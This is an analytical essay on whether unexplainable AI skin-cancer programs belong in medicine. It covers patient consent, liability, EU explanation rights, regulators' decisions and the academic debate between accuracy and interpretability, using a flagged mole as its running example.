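Suppose a program flags the mole on the woman's calf as melanoma, but her dermatologist examines it through a lens and sees nothing suspicious. The dermatologist can say what she looked for and did not find, but the program gives only a diagnosis, so she cannot tell whether it responded to something she missed or to a hair. She still has to decide whether to remove the mole and discuss the decision with her patient, and if it turns out badly, someone may be held responsible.

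### When the doctor sees nothing wrong

The dermatologist has several options that don't depend on knowing the program's reasons. She can clean the skin, take another photograph and check whether the verdict changes. She can also get a colleague's opinion, photograph the mole again in three months to see whether it has grown, or remove it.

The best option depends on how likely melanoma is, given both opinions. Suppose ten of every 1,000 moles this dermatologist considers harmless are melanomas, and the program has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80%. It would flag nine of the ten melanomas and 198 of the 990 harmless moles. A flag therefore raises the chance of melanoma from 1% to 4.3% (9 out of 207). A dermatologist who removes moles only above a 5% chance would keep watching this one, while a more cautious dermatologist might remove it.

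Real figures for this situation are hard to find. In the German trial of ADAE, doctors had found every lesion suspicious enough to remove, so the trial could not show how often the program is right about moles a dermatologist would have left alone. The calculation also assumes the program is as accurate on these moles as on others. It may be less accurate, because a melanoma that looks harmless to a dermatologist may also look unlike the melanomas in the training images.

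An explanation would help the dermatologist if it changed her estimate. If the program had outlined a hair and labelled it a streak, she could go back to 1%. If it had outlined a faint grey area she had overlooked, she might put the chance well above 4%.

### Can a patient share in a decision that nobody can explain?

Bjerring and Busch, in *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*, argue that reliance on black boxes conflicts with patient-centred medicine, in which doctor and patient exchange information and decide together. Their argument has four premises:

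1. AI systems will come to diagnose major diseases more accurately and reliably than doctors, using more of the evidence.
2. A doctor who knows of a better source should adopt its verdict unless something else outweighs this, just as a GP adopts a specialist's reading of a scan.
3. Many of the best systems are black boxes, so no expert can explain why a patient's data led to a particular verdict.
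4. A patient can make an informed decision only if the doctor can explain the recommendation.

If all four are true, a doctor who adopts the better verdict leaves her patient unable to make an informed decision.

Bjerring and Busch illustrate this with an imaginary patient, Mary. A network that is much more accurate than any specialist estimates her risk of an aggressive breast cancer at 92%, based on hundreds of facts in combinations that no scientist can interpret. When she asks why her risk is so high, her doctor can only say that the system is usually right. In a second version, the network ranks removing both breasts far above the treatment Mary would prefer. The doctor can describe the side effects of each treatment but can't explain why the one she prefers scored so low.

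They accept that Mary and her doctor can still discuss her values and turn down the top-ranked treatment, but they object that she wouldn't understand what she was turning down.

Bjerring and Busch's first premise is about future systems, and the tests of ADAE and PanDerm suggest that, for moles, it does not yet hold when the systems are compared with specialists. The woman's dermatologist also knows her history and has seen the rest of her skin. The dermatologist therefore has no general duty to defer to the program. A GP with less training and less information might have one, and Bjerring and Busch report a reviewer's similar suggestion about junior doctors.

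They also answer the objection that ordinary medicine is opaque too, since doctors prescribe some drugs without anyone knowing how they work. They reply that the doctor can at least tell the patient who took part in the drug's trials and how large the effect was. With a black box, the doctor may have nothing comparable to tell the patient, because the verdict could depend on an incomprehensible mixture of facts such as hair colour, coffee consumption and holidays in Italy.

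The facts about a drug trial describe how researchers tested the drug, not how it works in the body. A hospital can give a patient the same kind of facts about a skin-cancer program, such as how many people took part in the tests, what skin types they had and how many cancers the program missed. That patient is worse off than one taking the drug only if nobody has done those tests.

The fourth premise is the most open to dispute, because a patient may need to know her risks and options more than the mechanism behind a recommendation. To choose between a small operation now and a period of watching, the woman needs to know the chance of melanoma, the danger of waiting if it is one, and the risks of surgery. Her dermatologist can tell her this, at least roughly, without knowing which pixels mattered. If she chooses removal, a pathologist will settle the diagnosis. Mary's doctor cannot check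 a prediction of future cancer in this way, and Mary stands to lose both breasts, so her case makes explanation seem more necessary than it is for most moles.

However, a risk figure describes a group of patients, and an explanation can show that one patient does not belong in that group. If the program flagged the mole because of ink, the 4% does not apply to this woman. She doesn't need to understand the network, but it matters to her whether somebody could have found out why it flagged the mole.

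British law on consent is closer to the view that patients need to know their risks and options. In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the UK Supreme Court held that doctors must take reasonable care to tell patients about the material risks of a treatment and about reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to consider it significant. Such a person would probably want to know that a program had flagged her mole as melanoma, even if her dermatologist disagreed. The test does not obviously require the dermatologist to explain the network's calculations, but she should tell the patient that she can't explain them. In the United States, some states use a similar test, while others judge doctors by what the profession customarily discloses.

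### What patients say they want

The University of Bristol's *People want AI skin cancer checks to be safe* (2026) describes a study in which more than 2,300 patients, members of the public and GPs across the UK chose between detection tools that differed in accuracy, cost, place of use, backing from clinical guidelines and the range of skin tones used in development. All groups cared most about avoiding missed cancers, GPs even more than patients. People also preferred tools that health professionals use in GP surgeries to tools for home use, which would leave them without a clinician to talk to.

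The university does not list explanations among the characteristics that people compared, so these results cannot show how much accuracy anyone would give up for an explanation. Patients may want a human clinician partly because a clinician can answer questions, but they could also want reassurance or a physical examination.

*Patient Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Telemedicine in Dermatology* (2025), a review, cites a survey in which 119 of 141 patients (84%) favoured a dermatologist's diagnosis over a conflicting one from an AI model. But 68% preferred a dermatologist who used such a model to one who worked alone. In another survey, of 603 people, only 12% would accept a diagnosis of suspected skin cancer made by AI alone.

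Support is higher when a doctor stays involved. In *Patient perspectives of artificial intelligence as a medical device* (2023), British patients rated their comfort with AI as a support tool for GPs at a median of 85, with the middle half of answers between 65 and 100. *User and Developer Views on Using AI Technologies* (2025) reports interviews with 29 people, 25 of whom approved of using AI to help find skin cancers early. But 13 of the 29 were health professionals and five were AI researchers, so this is weak evidence about patients.

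Patients may be more willing to accept a computer's assessment when the alternative is a long wait. Skin Analytics, a British company that sells a program for assessing skin cancer, polled 268 patients who were being assessed for the disease. Of these, 62% would rather have a computer assess their skin than wait weeks for a dermatologist, according to Medical Device Network's *Poll finds NHS patients would rather be assessed by AI*. The question did not offer a prompt appointment with a dermatologist.

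### Who answers for a mistake?

If a dermatologist overrides the program's warning about a mole that turns out to be a melanoma, her patient's lawyer can point to the recorded warning. If she follows the warning and removes a harmless mole, she has left a scar and can't explain why the program flagged the mole. If the program clears a mole that worries her and she defers to it, she could leave a cancer untreated. In each case, people may later judge how she responded to a verdict she could not check.

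Fear of being sued over a missed melanoma is likely to push the dermatologist towards removing the mole. In the invented example, removing every flagged mole would mean 207 operations to find nine melanomas, or 23 operations per melanoma. That is about the same rate as for doctors who are not dermatologists, even though her own examination had found nothing.

Courts in Britain and the United States generally judge a doctor by the standards of the profession. The American legal scholars Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen argued in 2019 that this encourages doctors to use AI only to confirm what they already planned to do. A doctor who gives standard care is usually protected, even if she ignores correct advice to do something else. Leaving a mole that shows no suspicious signs is standard care, so the dermatologist would have a good defence. That defence would weaken if following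 up such alarms became normal practice.

Experiments with members of the public suggest how juries might react. In 2021 Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer asked 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor whose choice of drug dose had harmed a patient. When an AI system had recommended the standard dose, people judged the doctor more favourably for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When it had recommended an unusual dose, rejecting the advice and giving the standard dose did not similarly improve their view of the doctor.

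A 2025 experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues is closer to the case of the mole. Participants acted as jurors in a lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed an abnormality on a scan. They sided with the patient more often if an AI system had flagged the abnormality than if it had missed it too. Telling them how often the system was wrong weakened this effect, so the dermatologist's best evidence in court might be the program's false-alarm rate. Both experiments used written scenarios, without the deliberation and expert witnesses of a real trial. Neither tested whether an explanation from the program would have changed the judgements.

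Without an explanation, a doctor who overrides the program can record only that she examined the mole and found nothing. If an explanation showed that the program had mistaken hairs for streaks, she could write that in the patient's notes as her reason for overriding it. But if the program had outlined a genuine sign of melanoma and she had dismissed it, the outline would be evidence against her.

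According to *Ethical Issues in the Utilization of Black Boxes for Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* (Beltramin, Lamas and Bousquet, 2022), World Health Organization guidance holds the clinician alone responsible when she disagrees with the program. The guidance is not law. It is clear, but hard on a doctor who cannot find out why she and the program disagree.

A patient can also sue the manufacturer, but opacity makes it difficult to prove that a program was defective. A new EU directive on product liability, which expressly covers software, will make this easier for products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. Courts will be able to order a manufacturer to disclose evidence. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the patient need only show that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely. The court must then presume the defect or the link unless the manufacturer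 proves otherwise, so the patient can win even if no one has explained how the network reached its diagnosis.

### Does EU law require an explanation?

EU law gives individuals a right to an explanation of certain decisions, but this right does not usually cover a diagnosis that a doctor makes with a program's help. The law does not require every algorithmic decision to be interpretable, although people often claim that it does.

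The main right comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. It restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. That person can contest the decision and ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

The Court of Justice of the European Union explained what this phrase means in February 2025, in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the firm Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her credit as insufficient. The information the firm gave her afterwards suggested that her credit was very good.

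The Court held that she had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, and the firm must give one however complex the system is. A complex formula or a description of every step would not be enough. The Court suggested that telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be enough.

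In the terms used for skin-cancer programs, the Court rejected a bare trace and accepted a counterfactual. The words "actually applied" also mean that an explanation must be faithful to some degree, which the firm's account seems not to have been. Claiming a trade secret is not enough for the firm to refuse. According to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the firm must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

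The woman with the mole would not normally have this right, because her dermatologist makes the decision. She might have it if the doctor merely passed on the program's diagnosis. In an earlier case, SCHUFA, the Court held that a credit score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding about a contract, as Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains. How far this ruling extends to hospitals is unsettled.

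A patient would have the strongest claim to an explanation if a program discharged her without any doctor looking at her mole. The hospital might then have to tell her which features of the photograph, if different, would have changed the result. That would be difficult to do truthfully because image generators alter single signs imprecisely.

The EU's AI Act adds other duties, most of which do not yet apply to skin-cancer devices. An AI medical device counts as high-risk if an independent body has to assess it before sale, as is the case for the vast majority, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026). The current text of the main transparency duty, in the European Commission's *Article 13*, requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for its users to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Its instructions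 must state its accuracy and known risks. They must describe features that help to explain its output only "where applicable".

Article 13 protects hospitals and doctors rather than patients, and it does not clearly ban black boxes. A maker could argue that a dermatologist can interpret a calibrated percentage appropriately if she knows how the company tested the program. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* delayed Article 13's application to medical devices until 2 August 2028. Devices already on sale by then will be exempt until the maker significantly changes their design, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

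Article 86 of the Act also gives people affected by a decision the right to an explanation of the AI system's role in it and of its main elements. But the European Commission's *Article 86* shows that this right covers only systems listed in Annex III, such as those used for emergency patient triage. Medical devices are classed as high-risk under Annex I instead, so an ordinary mole-checking device gives patients no right under Article 86.

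| Rule | Who receives what | Does it cover a mole-checking device? | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR right to an explanation | The patient learns how the system used her data | Only if no doctor really makes the decision | In force since 2018 |
| AI Act, Article 50 | People learn that they are dealing directly with an AI system | Only if the patient uses it herself | In force since 2 August 2026 |
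| AI Act, Article 86 | The person affected gets an explanation of the system's role | Not unless Annex III lists that use | In force since 2 August 2026 |
| AI Act, Article 13 | The hospital or doctor gets information for interpreting the output | Usually | From 2 August 2028 |

Article 86 may have little effect before 2 December 2027, because the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk only apply from that date. The duties for medical devices could also change before 2028. The Commission can remove requirements that device law already covers, and Taylor Wessing describes a pending proposal to make device law the main framework for medical AI.

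Britain has its own version of the GDPR, which Parliament amended in 2025, and its courts do not have to follow the ruling in C-203/22. Under the amended rules, a decision is solely automated if no person is meaningfully involved in it. If such a decision is significant, the patient must be able to get information about it, contest it and have a person intervene. A dermatologist who examines the mole and makes up her own mind is meaningfully involved, so these safeguards would not apply to her decision.

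### What regulators accepted

American device law gives explanation a limited role. In 2016 Congress exempted some software that advises doctors from regulation as a medical device, if the doctor can independently review the basis for its recommendations. The exemption excludes software that analyses medical images. A program that analyses photographs of moles is therefore regulated as a device whether or not it explains its diagnoses, and the FDA can authorise it without an explanation. In 2024 the FDA and its British and Canadian counterparts published non-binding principles on transparency for such devices, which encourage makers to share the logic behind an output when it is available.

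In January 2024 the FDA authorised DermaSensor, a handheld device for doctors who are not dermatologists. The doctor holds its tip against a lesion she already considers suspicious. The device shines light into the skin, analyses the light that comes back, and displays either "Investigate Further", with a score from 1 to 10, or "Monitor". The score gives her some idea of how strong the warning is, but neither message names a feature she could look for.

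In the main trial, which included 224 cancers among 1,579 lesions, DermaSensor had a sensitivity of about 96% and a specificity of about 21%. About one in six lesions with a positive result was cancerous, as was about one in 29 with a negative result. The FDA limited the device to patients aged 40 and over and did not allow doctors to use it as the sole basis for a diagnosis. It also required the company to run further tests on groups that had few melanomas in the original studies. The agency used these limits and tests to address the device's weaknesses and did not require a reason for each result.

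Skin Analytics' program, DERM, has a larger role in Britain, where it analyses dermoscopy images of lesions that GPs have referred as possible cancers. In 2025 the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the NHS on treatments and technology, said hospitals could use DERM for three years while they collected more evidence. NICE judged that DERM detected cancers about as well as dermatologists working from photographs and could greatly reduce the number of patients they had to see. It also asked for better evidence on people with black or brown skin.

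These grounds largely match what people in the Bristol study wanted. But those people preferred tools that leave them in contact with a clinician, and some hospitals let DERM clear lesions without a dermatologist's review. If DERM wrongly clears a melanoma at one of these hospitals, no dermatologist is there to catch the mistake. If a patient asks why the program cleared her mole, the hospital would have to explain a decision that none of its doctors made.

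## Should medicine use accurate systems that cannot be explained?

NICE let hospitals use DERM largely because of its record, although no doctor can explain why it classifies a particular mole as harmless. Philosophers, doctors and computer scientists disagree about whether a good record is enough to justify using such a program.

### The case for relying on accuracy

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that it can be. The argument runs roughly as follows:

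1. Doctors' knowledge of how diseases and treatments work is patchy and sometimes wrong, so careful tests are often a better guide than explanations.
2. Medicine therefore accepts treatments that pass such tests even if nobody knows how they work.
3. Researchers can test a network's accuracy just as carefully.
4. Choosing a less accurate program harms patients through missed diseases and needless procedures.

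London concludes that medicine should not demand explanations from every program. In a passage that Hatherley and colleagues quote, London calls a blanket preference for simpler models "simply a lethal prejudice" unless other benefits to patients make up for the risk.

Doctors prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they are still uncertain how lithium steadies mood. Doctors have also been misled by explanations. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy, an extensive form of breast removal, on the theory that removing more tissue would make the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials later showed that the theory was false.

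Dermatologists already rely on this sort of record when they use the ABCD rule, whose weight of 1.3 for asymmetry does not come from the biology of melanoma. The claim about harm applies only if the readable program is less accurate. It is less secure for skin cancer because, in the Heidelberg comparison, the version that listed its criteria did about as well as the plain network.

The comparison with drugs has a weakness too. In a typical drug trial, researchers give the drug to some patients and not others, then compare how many in each group recover. Most tests of skin-cancer networks count how often the program's diagnosis from a stored photograph matches a pathologist's. The German study of ADAE used new patients, but surgeons removed every lesion regardless of the program's result, so the study could not show whether patients do better when doctors use ADAE.

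Some of the melanomas that doctors catch early might never have done harm, so a program that found more of these would have a higher sensitivity without saving any lives. To match a drug trial, researchers would have to assign clinics at random to work with or without the program, then count deaths, advanced melanomas and needless operations. London asks for trials that compare programs with standard care and measure outcomes that matter to patients. London's argument therefore already accounts for this objection, but it doesn't yet support using a program that has passed only a test on photographs.

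In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote (2023) adds that a drug's tested effects carry over to new settings more reliably than a network's accuracy does. A lithium tablet contains the same compound in every hospital, whereas a network's input changes with the camera, the lighting and any ink on the skin. Grote cites networks that seemed to detect Covid-19 accurately in chest X-rays but relied on text markers and the position of patients' shoulders.

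### Low risk for the wrong reason

Critics of black boxes often cite a program that predicted which pneumonia patients would die. As Quinn and colleagues explain, it rated people with asthma as low-risk because it had no information about how intensively hospitals had treated them. These patients had been very ill, and the extra treatment had saved them. The researchers who reported the problem preferred a less accurate model they could read, because they could correct its weight for asthma.

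London replies that the program had correctly predicted who dies under usual care. It would be wrong only if it were used to decide who needs that care. On this view, the remedy is to test each program on the exact decision it will inform.

A skin-cancer network that relies on ink has the same fault, and testing it on unmarked moles can reveal this. But the Heidelberg team had to suspect ink before they could test for it, and an explanation can sometimes show researchers what to suspect.

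### What does a reliable program entitle a doctor to believe?

Durán and Jongsma defend black boxes with a theory called computational reliabilism:

1. A doctor is justified in believing a result if it comes from a process that is right most of the time.
2. Four kinds of evidence can show that a process is reliable, even if nobody can follow its steps: tests against known answers and real data, checks that the results don't depend on quirks of the model, a history of successes and failures, and the judgement of experts.
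3. Some black boxes have enough of this evidence.

A doctor is then justified in believing what those programs report. Durán and Jongsma doubt that explanations could provide this justification instead, because the software that produces them is usually opaque as well. A dermatologist has no grounds for thinking that an appealing heat map reflects how the network works unless someone has tested the heat map too. But Durán and Jongsma also call transparency "necessary, although not sufficient" for establishing reliability, which is hard to reconcile with their claim that reliabilism does not require it.

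A program can be right most of the time and still be wrong about most of the moles it flags. In the invented trial that illustrated sensitivity and specificity, four out of five flags were wrong, but 760 of the 765 clearances were right. A doctor therefore needs separate accuracy figures for flags and clearances.

She also needs figures for patients like hers. The German study included hardly anyone with dark skin, so it gives a doctor almost no grounds for trusting or doubting ADAE's result for such a patient. Durán and Jongsma accept that reliability depends on the setting. They give the example of Watson for Oncology, a program that advises on cancer treatment, whose reliability differed between hospitals in New York and Copenhagen.

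They also do not think that a justified belief is enough to decide what to do. Suppose a program reports that a premature baby has a raised risk of sepsis, a life-threatening infection. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. Both groups would say they were putting safety first. A dermatologist who puts the chance of melanoma at 4% faces a similar choice between cutting out the lesion and monitoring it.

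Durán and Jongsma also point out that doctors take responsibility for using MRI scanners they cannot fully explain. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, answer a similar argument about drugs by pointing to radiography machines. Only specialists may operate these machines, and they must know something of how the machines work to control their failures. Engineers also understand how a scanner forms an image, but nobody can say how a network reached its diagnosis, so a network is more like aspirin than an MRI scanner. Still, a dermatologist can learn that a program does badly on small lesions without knowing why, and this helps her decide when to ignore it.

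### Do current explanations give false comfort?

In 2021 Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam criticised the hope that explanations would make medical AI safe to use. Their case can be put like this:

1. An explanation of one diagnosis helps a doctor only if she can tell whether the explanation is sound.
2. With current methods she has to rely on intuition, for example on whether the highlighted area looks right.
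3. A convincing explanation can therefore make her trust a wrong diagnosis.
4. Thorough validation on new patients in new places shows how well a program works without creating this risk.

Some researchers conclude that hospitals should rely on validation. They say explanations may still help developers study a program's overall behaviour, but doctors should not use them to judge single cases.

In an article described in Health Exec's *Explainable AI’s pros ‘not what they appear’*, Babic and colleagues use the term "ersatz understanding" for what people get from an account constructed after the fact. They think such accounts give doctors the false impression that they understand the black box better. In Undark's *Unpacking the Black Box in Artificial Intelligence for Medicine*, the computer scientist Zachary Lipton complains that people look at "the pretty pictures" and choose the one that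 matches what they already wanted to see.

Some heat-map methods failed randomisation tests, which supports this position, as does the interpretability gap. The evidence that explanations mislead dermatologists is weaker, though written explanations did mislead lay people.

Cinà and colleagues reply that the criticism applies mainly to images. If a program that reads health records singles out a patient's glucose level, a doctor knows what that means and can consider whether it makes sense. A single pixel has no such meaning, so a heat map doesn't allow the same check. This reply supports explanations in general, but the criticism still applies to heat maps of moles. A dermatologist can more easily check a system that names its findings, such as grey patterns, because she can look for them through her lens.

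They also reply that a hospital can demand both validation and explanation. Many researchers misuse p-values, a common statistical measure, but researchers in general haven't given up significance tests because of it. Explanations could also help doctors catch faults early. If several dermatologists noticed that a program kept outlining hairs as streaks, they could report it, and the developers could test for the fault. The explanations would only have to be right often enough for a pattern to show up.

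Cinà and colleagues also want developers to use explanations to discard implausible models before paying for a trial, since most trials of new drugs fail. London argues that these failures show plausibility is a poor guide to what works, because the drugs had plausible theories behind them. For skin cancer, the answer may depend on what the explanation reveals. Developers can be suspicious of a network that relies on rulers, because a ruler is not a symptom of melanoma. They have less reason to discard one that relies on an unfamiliar texture, which might be a sign of melanoma that dermatologists have missed.

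*Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* (2026) observes that people often turn to a program's explanations to restore confidence after it meets unfamiliar conditions or works less well for some groups of patients. But the explanations can be unstable too. In such a case, a dermatologist would learn more from a new count of the melanomas the program missed at her own clinic.

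### Can developers avoid the black box?

Rudin agrees that explanations added afterwards are unreliable, but wants developers to replace the black box:

1. A post hoc explanation is wrong for some cases, and the user cannot tell which.
2. Doctors making high-stakes decisions need reasons they can depend on.
3. Interpretable models can often match black boxes, especially when the data consist of meaningful features such as age or blood pressure.

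On this view, nobody should use a black box for such decisions unless its supporters have shown that no interpretable model is as accurate. Hatherley and colleagues quote Rudin's further claim that readability can improve accuracy, because developers who understand their results can process the data better next time. Rudin and Radin suggest that an interpretable model may always be possible and that "we just have not been trying".

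Photographs are a harder case because their raw data have no medical meaning. A developer could write a rule that adds a point towards melanoma if the pixel in row 80, column 95 is dark. Anyone could follow this rule, but it would be useless because moving the camera by a millimetre would make it apply to a different bit of skin. For a readable rule to be useful, a doctor or a neural network must first turn the pixels into findings such as streaks. If a doctor does this, the program depends on what she sees, and if a network does it, that step is opaque.

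In response, Grote distinguishes two versions of the proposal. The strong version allows only simple models, and Grote doubts that it is feasible. The moderate version combines a neural network with parts that people can read. The main example is a program that compares new mammograms with earlier cases, much as radiologists do. Grote considers this approach more promising than post hoc explanation or reliabilism.

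For skin cancer, the Heidelberg system fits the moderate version. Its accuracy gives some support to Rudin's position, although only the system's last step is fully readable.

Rudin's condition is also hard to meet literally, because no number of failed attempts proves that a readable model is impossible. A clinic could instead ask whether the best readable program so far matches the best black box on the same lesions. If it does worse, supporters of accuracy can argue for the black box. Regina Barzilay, a computer scientist who develops programs for breast cancer, tells Undark that networks can capture patterns too subtle for the human eye. She asks whether patients should go without the benefit because human vision is limited.

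### Good advice that doctors reject

Hatherley and colleagues question whether accuracy is the right thing to maximise:

1. A diagnostic program is worth using if it improves patients' health.
2. Its effect on their health depends on how doctors and patients respond to its output, as well as on its accuracy.
3. Doctors may respond worse to a program they cannot understand.

A program that doctors understand could therefore do more good than a more accurate black box. Hatherley and colleagues turn London's phrase around and say that preferring accurate black boxes may itself be a lethal prejudice. They do not want to ban black boxes, and they accept that some may bring large benefits.

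Their main evidence is algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a program's advice even after seeing it do well. People are more prone to this if they are experts in the field, have seen the program make a mistake, or find it opaque.

Suppose a dermatologist would miss 100 melanomas on her own. A system she cannot interpret flags 90 of them, but she acts on only 40% of its warnings and removes 36. A system she can interpret flags only 80, but she acts on 60% of its warnings because she understands them, and removes 48. The less accurate system leads her to remove more melanomas, though she probably also acts on more of its false alarms.

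The result depends on how much readability changes her behaviour. If she acted on 42% of the readable program's warnings, she would remove only about 34 melanomas, and the black box would be better. The few figures available suggest the change may be small. In the first Heidelberg study, explanations raised clinicians' agreement with the system by 2.4 percentage points, although that figure covers all lesions, not just those where they had disagreed with it. The dermatologists in the experiment by Küper and colleagues ignored most of the good advice, but none of it came with an explanation.

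Doctors also want different things from a program. Hatherley and colleagues cite interviews in which some pathologists wanted a program to be as accurate as possible. Others wanted it only to point out suspicious areas for them to examine, and said that for this "it doesn't have to be very accurate". A dermatologist might likewise accept a less accurate program if it only picked out moles for her to look at, but she could not if it sent patients home before she saw them.

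Patients may agree with London. Hatherley and colleagues mention a study of citizens' juries, in which members of the public hear evidence and discuss it. The jurors were less inclined to put explanation above accuracy in healthcare than in other fields.

### Dermatologists can't fully explain themselves either

Defenders of black boxes often compare them with doctors:

1. Experienced dermatologists often recognise a melanoma at a glance and cannot say exactly how.
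2. The reasons they give later may be invented.
3. Medicine still trusts them because of their training and their record.

Medicine should then trust a network with an equally good record. Hatherley and colleagues quote the philosopher John Zerilli and co-authors, who write that people are often mistaken about their own motives and hide this by inventing reasons afterwards. MYCIN's builders had noticed something similar when physicians could not explain rules they followed every day. Clinicians in the first Heidelberg study also tended to choose different criteria for the same lesion. Some of that disagreement is harmless, since a melanoma can have many signs, but the disagreement suggests that a dermatologist's list of reasons is only a rough guide to how she reached her diagnosis.

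A dermatologist's training differs from a network's, however. She knows what ink, rulers and hair are, so nobody has to test whether she mistakes a ruler for a sign of cancer. She also tends to make mistakes that her colleagues would recognise. Grote notes that networks tend to rely on an image's texture where people would rely on shape, so a network with the same error rate may fail on lesions that no doctor would get wrong. A consistent error in a program could also harm more patients than one dermatologist's would, because it affects every clinic that uses the program.

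A doctor is also answerable for her decisions. Quinn and colleagues point out that doctors may have to justify their advice to patients, other doctors and regulators. Unlike a network, a doctor can lose her licence or feel ashamed of missing a cancer. But the law can make the hospital and the manufacturer answerable for the network, and neither has to explain a particular diagnosis to be held responsible. This difference is therefore a stronger reason to settle who is responsible before using a program than to insist on an explanation.

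The ability to question a dermatologist matters more. If a colleague asks why she suspects the mole on the woman's calf, she might mention irregular streaks at the lower left. The streaks may have had nothing to do with her first impression, but her colleague can still check for them, and if they turn out to be hairs, the two of them can reconsider. Even if her answer is a poor explanation of how she formed her suspicion, it can be a useful justification because someone else can check it against the mole. When a network outputs only "melanoma", the colleague has no stated reason to check.

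People can examine a network's general behavior more thoroughly than a dermatologist's, although they learn more from the dermatologist about a single mole. A developer can give a network the same mole with and without ink, or test it on 10,000 lesions in an afternoon. A dermatologist could not get through that many, and she might remember the mole the second time. London also argues that researchers can measure and improve a program's accuracy more easily than a doctor's.

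### When there is no dermatologist to ask

Some writers think the need for an explanation depends on where a program is used and what the alternative is. *The ethical requirement of explainability for AI-DSS in healthcare* (2024), a review of published arguments, describes a proposal by Kempt and colleagues, who argue that in regions with few experts, wider access to care may justify a lower standard of explanation until more experts are available.

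A program that catches most melanomas could be a great improvement for patients who would otherwise see nobody. But a region without dermatologists also has nobody to notice the program's mistakes, and its patients and cameras may differ from those behind the training images. Testing the program on local patients would therefore matter more for safety there than having it explain its diagnoses.

The same worry arises when a hospital lets a program declare moles harmless without a doctor. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (2025) reviews the arguments on both sides. It finds the case against black boxes that act on their own compelling, but not the case against every program that lacks explanations. Hatherley's argument from doctors' behaviour does not apply to programs that act on their own, because no doctor interprets their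 results. The objection to them must rest on the fact that nobody is there to catch an error or answer the patient's questions.

*Re-focusing explainability in medicine* concludes that patients and doctors need to know where the data came from, how well the program performs, how uncertain it is and whether it may be biased. They may not be looking for an explanation of how the algorithm works, and a clinic could provide all the other information for a black box.

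### What would a clinic have to show?

Suppose the woman's clinic wants to buy a skin-cancer program. Each position would require something different first:

| Position | Before the clinic adopts the program |
|---|---|
| Accuracy matters most (London) | A trial shows that patients do at least as well as with usual care. The clinic limits the program to the tasks in that trial and keeps checking its accuracy. |
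| A reliable process justifies belief (Durán and Jongsma) | The program has passed all four kinds of check, and the doctors have learned its limits and still decide what to do. |
| Current explanations give false comfort (Ghassemi and co-authors) | The program has done well on new patients at other clinics. Doctors do not use heat maps to judge single cases. |
| Use interpretable models (Rudin) | No readable program is as accurate. If one is, the clinic buys that instead. |
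| Interpretability has its own value (Hatherley and co-authors) | Doctors have tried both kinds of program, and the clinic has compared their decisions and their patients' outcomes. |

ADAE would partly satisfy Ghassemi and co-authors, because researchers tested it on new patients at several hospitals. London would still want to know whether patients benefit. Rudin would ask why the clinic had not chosen a system like the Heidelberg one, which had about the same balanced accuracy. The two systems were tested on different lesions, so the clinic could answer Rudin only by testing both on the same lesions.
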